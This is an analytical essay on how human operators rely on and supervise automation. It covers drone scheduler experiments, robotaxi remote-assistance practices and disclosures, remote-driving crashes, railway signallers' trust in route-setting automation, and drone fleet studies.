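When the scheduler scored possible plans, it gave each goal a weight of 1.0 if the goal was on and 0.05 if it was off. Destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when off, so that the scheduler would never plan an attack unless that goal was on.

Suppose plan X scores 0.9 for area and 0.2 for tracking, and plan Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. With only area switched on, X gets 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.91 and Y gets 0.54, so the scheduler proposes X. With both goals on, X gets 1.1 and Y gets 1.3, so it proposes Y.

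Thirty people, 21 years old on average and nearly all without military experience, each flew two 20-minute missions. Ten had a scheduler with fixed goals, ten could switch on one goal at a time, and ten could switch on any combination. In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes, for example from searching to tracking.

The three versions did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. People who could combine goals had better situation awareness than those with fixed goals, as measured by how well they updated the identity of unknown targets. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The extra control did not raise workload, and its users answered messages faster at some points.

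People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, but satisfaction with the scheduler's plans did not differ significantly. Clare and colleagues say that operators clearly preferred the version with combined goals, but each person used only one version, so nobody could compare them. Higher confidence is also not obviously an improvement when mission results are no better. In an earlier planning experiment that they describe, six people gave the highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control over the goals, yet the best plans by the official criteria came from an interface without that control. Those participants may have cared about risks that the official criteria ignored.

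When the orders were to search for new targets, people who could set only one goal at a time found more of them in the first five minutes than either of the other groups. But they changed goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. Three of the ten people in the single-goal group also destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare's (2010) thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, describes this as a trade-off between pursuing a single goal well and breaking the rules.

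The paper suggests that all the switching made errors more likely. This is plausible, since someone who has to drop one goal to select another can easily lose track of a restriction. But chance is also a reasonable explanation. If three violations were spread at random among 30 people, all three would fall in the same group of ten about 9 per cent of the time.

The experiment did not measure how often operators accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. Researchers could test this by having the scheduler occasionally propose a plan that breaks the current orders. If operators who set the goals themselves accepted more of these plans, control over the goals would be increasing over-reliance even as it improved most plans. These operators might assume that a plan built on their own goals must be right.

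## Do the findings hold in service?

Nearly all the operators described so far used a simulator for a few hours at most, and nobody got hurt when they chose badly. People who supervise automation for a living have had longer to learn what it does, and their bad choices can hurt people. Some also have much less say over the mode than a student in an experiment.

### Robotaxi staff who answer requests

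In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles from a distance. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff can give a lorry information or advice but can't drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies' letters describe somewhat different jobs for their remote staff.

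| Company | What remote staff do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice when a lorry requests it | No |
| Waymo | Answer requests from the vehicle, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle | No, though a tool that Waymo has used only in training can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Motional and May Mobility | Approve a plan that the vehicle proposes, or suggest another | No |
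| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance on request | No |
| Tesla | Answer help requests, change the route or move the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

A Waymo vehicle sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane. The system assigns the request to an agent trained for that kind of problem, who usually answers within seconds. Meanwhile the vehicle keeps driving itself, and in most cases it resolves the problem before the answer arrives. The vehicle checks any advice it receives against its sensor data and can reject it. The agent then waits for the next request, which may come from any vehicle in the fleet.

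Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but this ratio is weak evidence of how many vehicles one person can supervise, because the agents don't continuously monitor any of them.

By September the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. The article repeats the figure of 70 agents but treats it as Waymo's total staff of agents rather than the number on duty at once. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each. Dividing the September fleet by the number of agents in February would also be a mistake, since Waymo may have hired more.

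An agent who only answers requests has almost no choice of mode. She has to answer even if she trusts the vehicle's driving completely, and she can't switch to manual control if she distrusts it. Tesla's operators have more options, but they may take direct control only after everything else has failed and only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They also can't connect to a car whenever they like. A log of their actions would therefore mostly record the company's procedure and give little evidence of which mode they prefer.

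The work at Motional and May Mobility is the closest to management by consent, except that the vehicle can still refuse a plan the agent has approved. Agents could over-rely on the automation by approving plans without really looking at them. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to resolve a request, and Waymo on correctness and handling time. Pilots working by consent missed more conflicts when they were short of time, so it would be worth knowing whether remote agents do too.

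### What the companies don't disclose

Nobody outside the companies can currently check whether the findings hold in service. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The senator also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would have been fairly close to an override rate.

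Waymo's published staffing figures don't show how often its vehicles request help, because they are consistent with very different rates. The vehicles drive about 4 million miles a week. To illustrate, suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time and the agents are busy half the time. They would then handle about 700,000 requests a week, or one every 6 miles. If they were busy 5 per cent of the time, they would handle about 70,000, or one every 57 miles.

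Waymo objects that the raw number of requests is not material because the vehicle resolves most of them on its own. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of times a vehicle acted on an agent's advice, which Waymo could publish instead. Motional has reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

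Testing reliance requires knowing how often operators correctly accept and correctly reject the automation's proposals. Even a complete count of interventions would not be enough to work this out, because somebody would also have to review the recordings and decide which proposals were right.

### Five collisions and a school bus

The public data on remote driving come from crash reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five collisions under remote control in Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator, and notes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Because companies file these reports after a crash, the data cannot show how often remote takeovers end in one. Five collisions would be 10 per cent of 50 takeovers but 0.01 per cent of 50,000.

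UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that a remote operator in Dallas drove a car into a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph after the car had stopped between the SUV and a concrete mixer. In Austin, operators hit a dumpster at about 1 mph, a construction barrier at 9 mph and, after mounting a kerb, a metal fence at 8 mph. The fifth car hit a tree stump in Houston.

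Remote control accounts for about 14 per cent of the 36 robotaxi incident reports Tesla had filed, which is probably far more than its share of the miles driven. But operators take over when the automation is already stuck in an awkward place, where anyone might scrape something. A fairer comparison would be with staff who move stuck cars from the driver's seat.

Remote driving also brings back the signal delay that led engineers to supervisory control. Tesla didn't tell the senator how long its delay is. The speed limit at least reduces the damage, and all four reported speeds were below it.

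Remote staff can also cause harm without driving, by giving a vehicle bad advice. Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This reverses the usual problem, in which a person accepts bad advice from the automation.

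One case shows that the vehicle's check can fail, but not how often. Suppose an agent gives bad advice once in 100 answers and the vehicle fails to catch one in 20 of those. If the two mistakes are independent, bad advice will get through once in 2,000 answers. It will get through more often if something misleads both the agent and the vehicle, such as a lorry hiding the stop sign. An agent who knows that the vehicle checks her advice may also take less care over it.

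### Drivers who have to keep watching

Drivers of partly automated cars can switch the automation on and off as they please, but they have to watch the road the whole time. Vasta and Biondi noted that research is mixed on whether drivers look away more with the automation on.

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 led to one of the best-known official findings of over-reliance. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision, left its lane where the motorway divides and hit the barrier at about 70 mph. The NTSB concluded in 2020 that the driver hadn't reacted because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention.

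Investigators can find over-reliance too readily after a crash, because any check that would have prevented the crash looks worthwhile in hindsight. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger in this case than in most, because checking would have been the better choice even without knowing how the trip would end. The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he had good reason to expect trouble there, and looking up would have taken almost no effort.

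The case also raises a doubt about remedies that teach people where automation fails. This driver apparently knew where it failed, but that didn't help him when he needed to act on it. He differs from the drivers in the Purdue experiment who may have misjudged the help they needed because they had never driven with it.

However, the NTSB investigated one driver, whose car ran software from 2018. Its findings can't show how many others looked at their phones on the same stretch and arrived safely. Finding that out would take recordings of ordinary journeys that include where drivers looked, when they switched the automation on and how often they had to correct it.

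### Signallers with five years' experience

Railway signallers provide better evidence on trust, because researchers both watched them work and asked what they thought of the automation. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied 21 men in four British signalling centres, all of whom had used Automatic Route Setting for at least five years. This system uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which train goes first when some are late.

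The signallers could turn the system off completely, disable it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it did. Earlier research had found that they rarely turned it off completely but often intervened briefly. Few laboratory experiments allow such interventions, since most make people choose between automation and manual control.

A researcher sat beside each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded his activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. They spent most of the remaining time on planning and communication. Nobody left his workstation for three minutes or more. When automation rarely fails, such breaks could be sensible, as the calculation of the best checking interval showed.

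The signallers' overall trust was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted the system. Yet only one chose to work without it. Most considered it less competent than themselves. They agreed that it worked well in normal conditions and tended to think it worked badly during disruption. This is good evidence from daily work that people can rely on automation without trusting it much, provided they can step in easily.

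Balfe and colleagues compared trust with behaviour in 19 signallers. They ranked signallers observed at the same workstation by how much they intervened, so that differences in traffic wouldn't distort the results. The eight who intervened least trusted the system more than the five who intervened most. They also rated their understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions higher. The two groups' ratings of its competence didn't differ significantly.

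The link between low trust and more intervention agrees with the pasteurisation plant experiments. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation, because the signallers' understanding of the system mattered more to their trust than its competence did. Their study can't really support that. Laboratory researchers varied the automation's reliability and found that trust followed it. The signallers all used the same system and agreed that it did well in normal running, so their ratings could reflect little difference in competence.

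The understanding result also has problems. Signallers who intervened little were also more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although the paper says the system doesn't indicate which route it will set. They may have given favourable answers because they liked the system. Intervening a lot could also make the system seem less predictable, since each intervention changes the situation it has to deal with.

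The researchers compared 19 statements for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, which makes 57 tests on few people. About three should be significant by chance, and nine were. But people who agree with one favourable statement tend to agree with the others, so chance findings would come in clusters. A single observation is also a rough measure of how someone works. One signaller was watched twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, and he intervened much more one time than the other.

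The study's monitoring results differ most from the laboratory findings. Muir and Moray found that people monitored trusted automation less, but in this study the signallers who monitored least didn't differ in trust from those who monitored most. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is also possible that after five years, monitoring becomes a professional habit that depends little on trust.

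### Experienced pilots and a growing fleet

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to working practice with drones than most of the earlier experiments, although it still used a simulator. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, supervised drones inspecting five buildings, using a headset that showed the city as a three-dimensional model on a table. Each drone could inspect by itself, follow waypoints the pilot had placed, or fly under manual control. Pilots could fly only one drone manually at a time, while the rest carried on.

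Each pilot completed three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times to ask the pilot about its progress and the state of the drones.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

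Pilots intervened by hand more with 5 drones and left more to the automation with 15. One said that with a small fleet he could change the waypoints to finish the smaller buildings first, but with a large one he concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another prepared for the large fleet by placing waypoints before take-off. The pilots seem to have left more to the automation because they had less attention to spare, not because they trusted it more. Airline pilots gave the same reason for moving towards management by exception when they were busy.

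The simulator produced more GPS failures in larger fleets, so the number of drones wasn't the only thing that changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 drones is a practical range, but awareness of drone status had already dropped considerably at 10, so the lower end of that range looks more convincing.

The fall in productivity per drone in the fleet of 15 is weaker evidence of overload than it appears. The buildings had 532 inspection points, so if each point counted once, 15 drones could cover at most 35.5 points each, fewer than the average of 38.2 in the fleet of 10. Productivity per drone would then have fallen even with a perfect supervisor. Together the 15 drones covered about 480 points, or 90 per cent of the total.

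The pilots' preferences may be more revealing than their scores. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for real operations. One said ten would be pushing it and added, "15 I only do in a simulator." An unlicensed pilot preferred 15 because that many covered the most ground. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may feel less at risk in a simulation. If so, an experiment that lets people choose how much to automate may record how they behave when a crash has no consequences.

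### What the laboratory leaves out

Frequent failures are probably the main reason the experiments may not reflect real work. The automation in them was often wrong in 10 to 40 per cent of cases. Suppose instead that a remote agent answers 200 requests a shift and one proposal in 1,000 is wrong. She would meet a wrong one about every five shifts, and researchers would need 250 shifts, or about a year of work, to see her handle 50 of them. Experiments therefore need a higher failure rate, but people who expect frequent errors look for them, so participants may catch a larger share of mistakes than operators would with systems that rarely fail.

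Short exposure is a bigger limitation when studying trust and preference than when studying performance on a single task. Forty trials in nine minutes can show how an error affects trust, but not what someone will think of the system after five years. The signallers had had time to learn when their system was useful and used it accordingly, so a newcomer's opinion would have predicted theirs poorly.

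The lack of personal risk could distort the results in either direction. People with nothing to lose may leave more to the automation, as some pilots did when they took on 15 drones. They may also enjoy taking the controls in a way they wouldn't with passengers on board. At work, operators can face consequences for their mistakes. Waymo, for example, withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This could make agents check more carefully, or merely follow the procedure when their own judgement would have been better.

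The large number of students among the participants matters less when the same people try several modes to compare which works better for them. It matters more when measuring how much people rely on automation overall, since students may be slower than professionals to hand over a task. Testing experts doesn't settle a question either if the experiment stages the wrong kind of failure, as Jamieson and Skraaning's dispute with Wickens's team shows.

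Working operators also follow rules that experiments usually leave out. Much of the research on preference assumes that people can choose a mode, but robotaxi agents' employers have mostly made that choice for them. Findings about why operators switch modes apply better to signallers and drivers, who can intervene whenever they want. Research on how people judge a proposal under time pressure is more useful for understanding robotaxi agents.

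Robotaxi companies could test those findings without putting anyone at risk. Waymo already trains its agents with playbacks of real recorded events. If it mixed recordings with known right answers into agents' live requests, including some in which the obvious answer is wrong, it could measure how often experienced agents give good advice and how often they miss a problem. Agents must not be able to spot the recordings, or they would probably take more care than usual.
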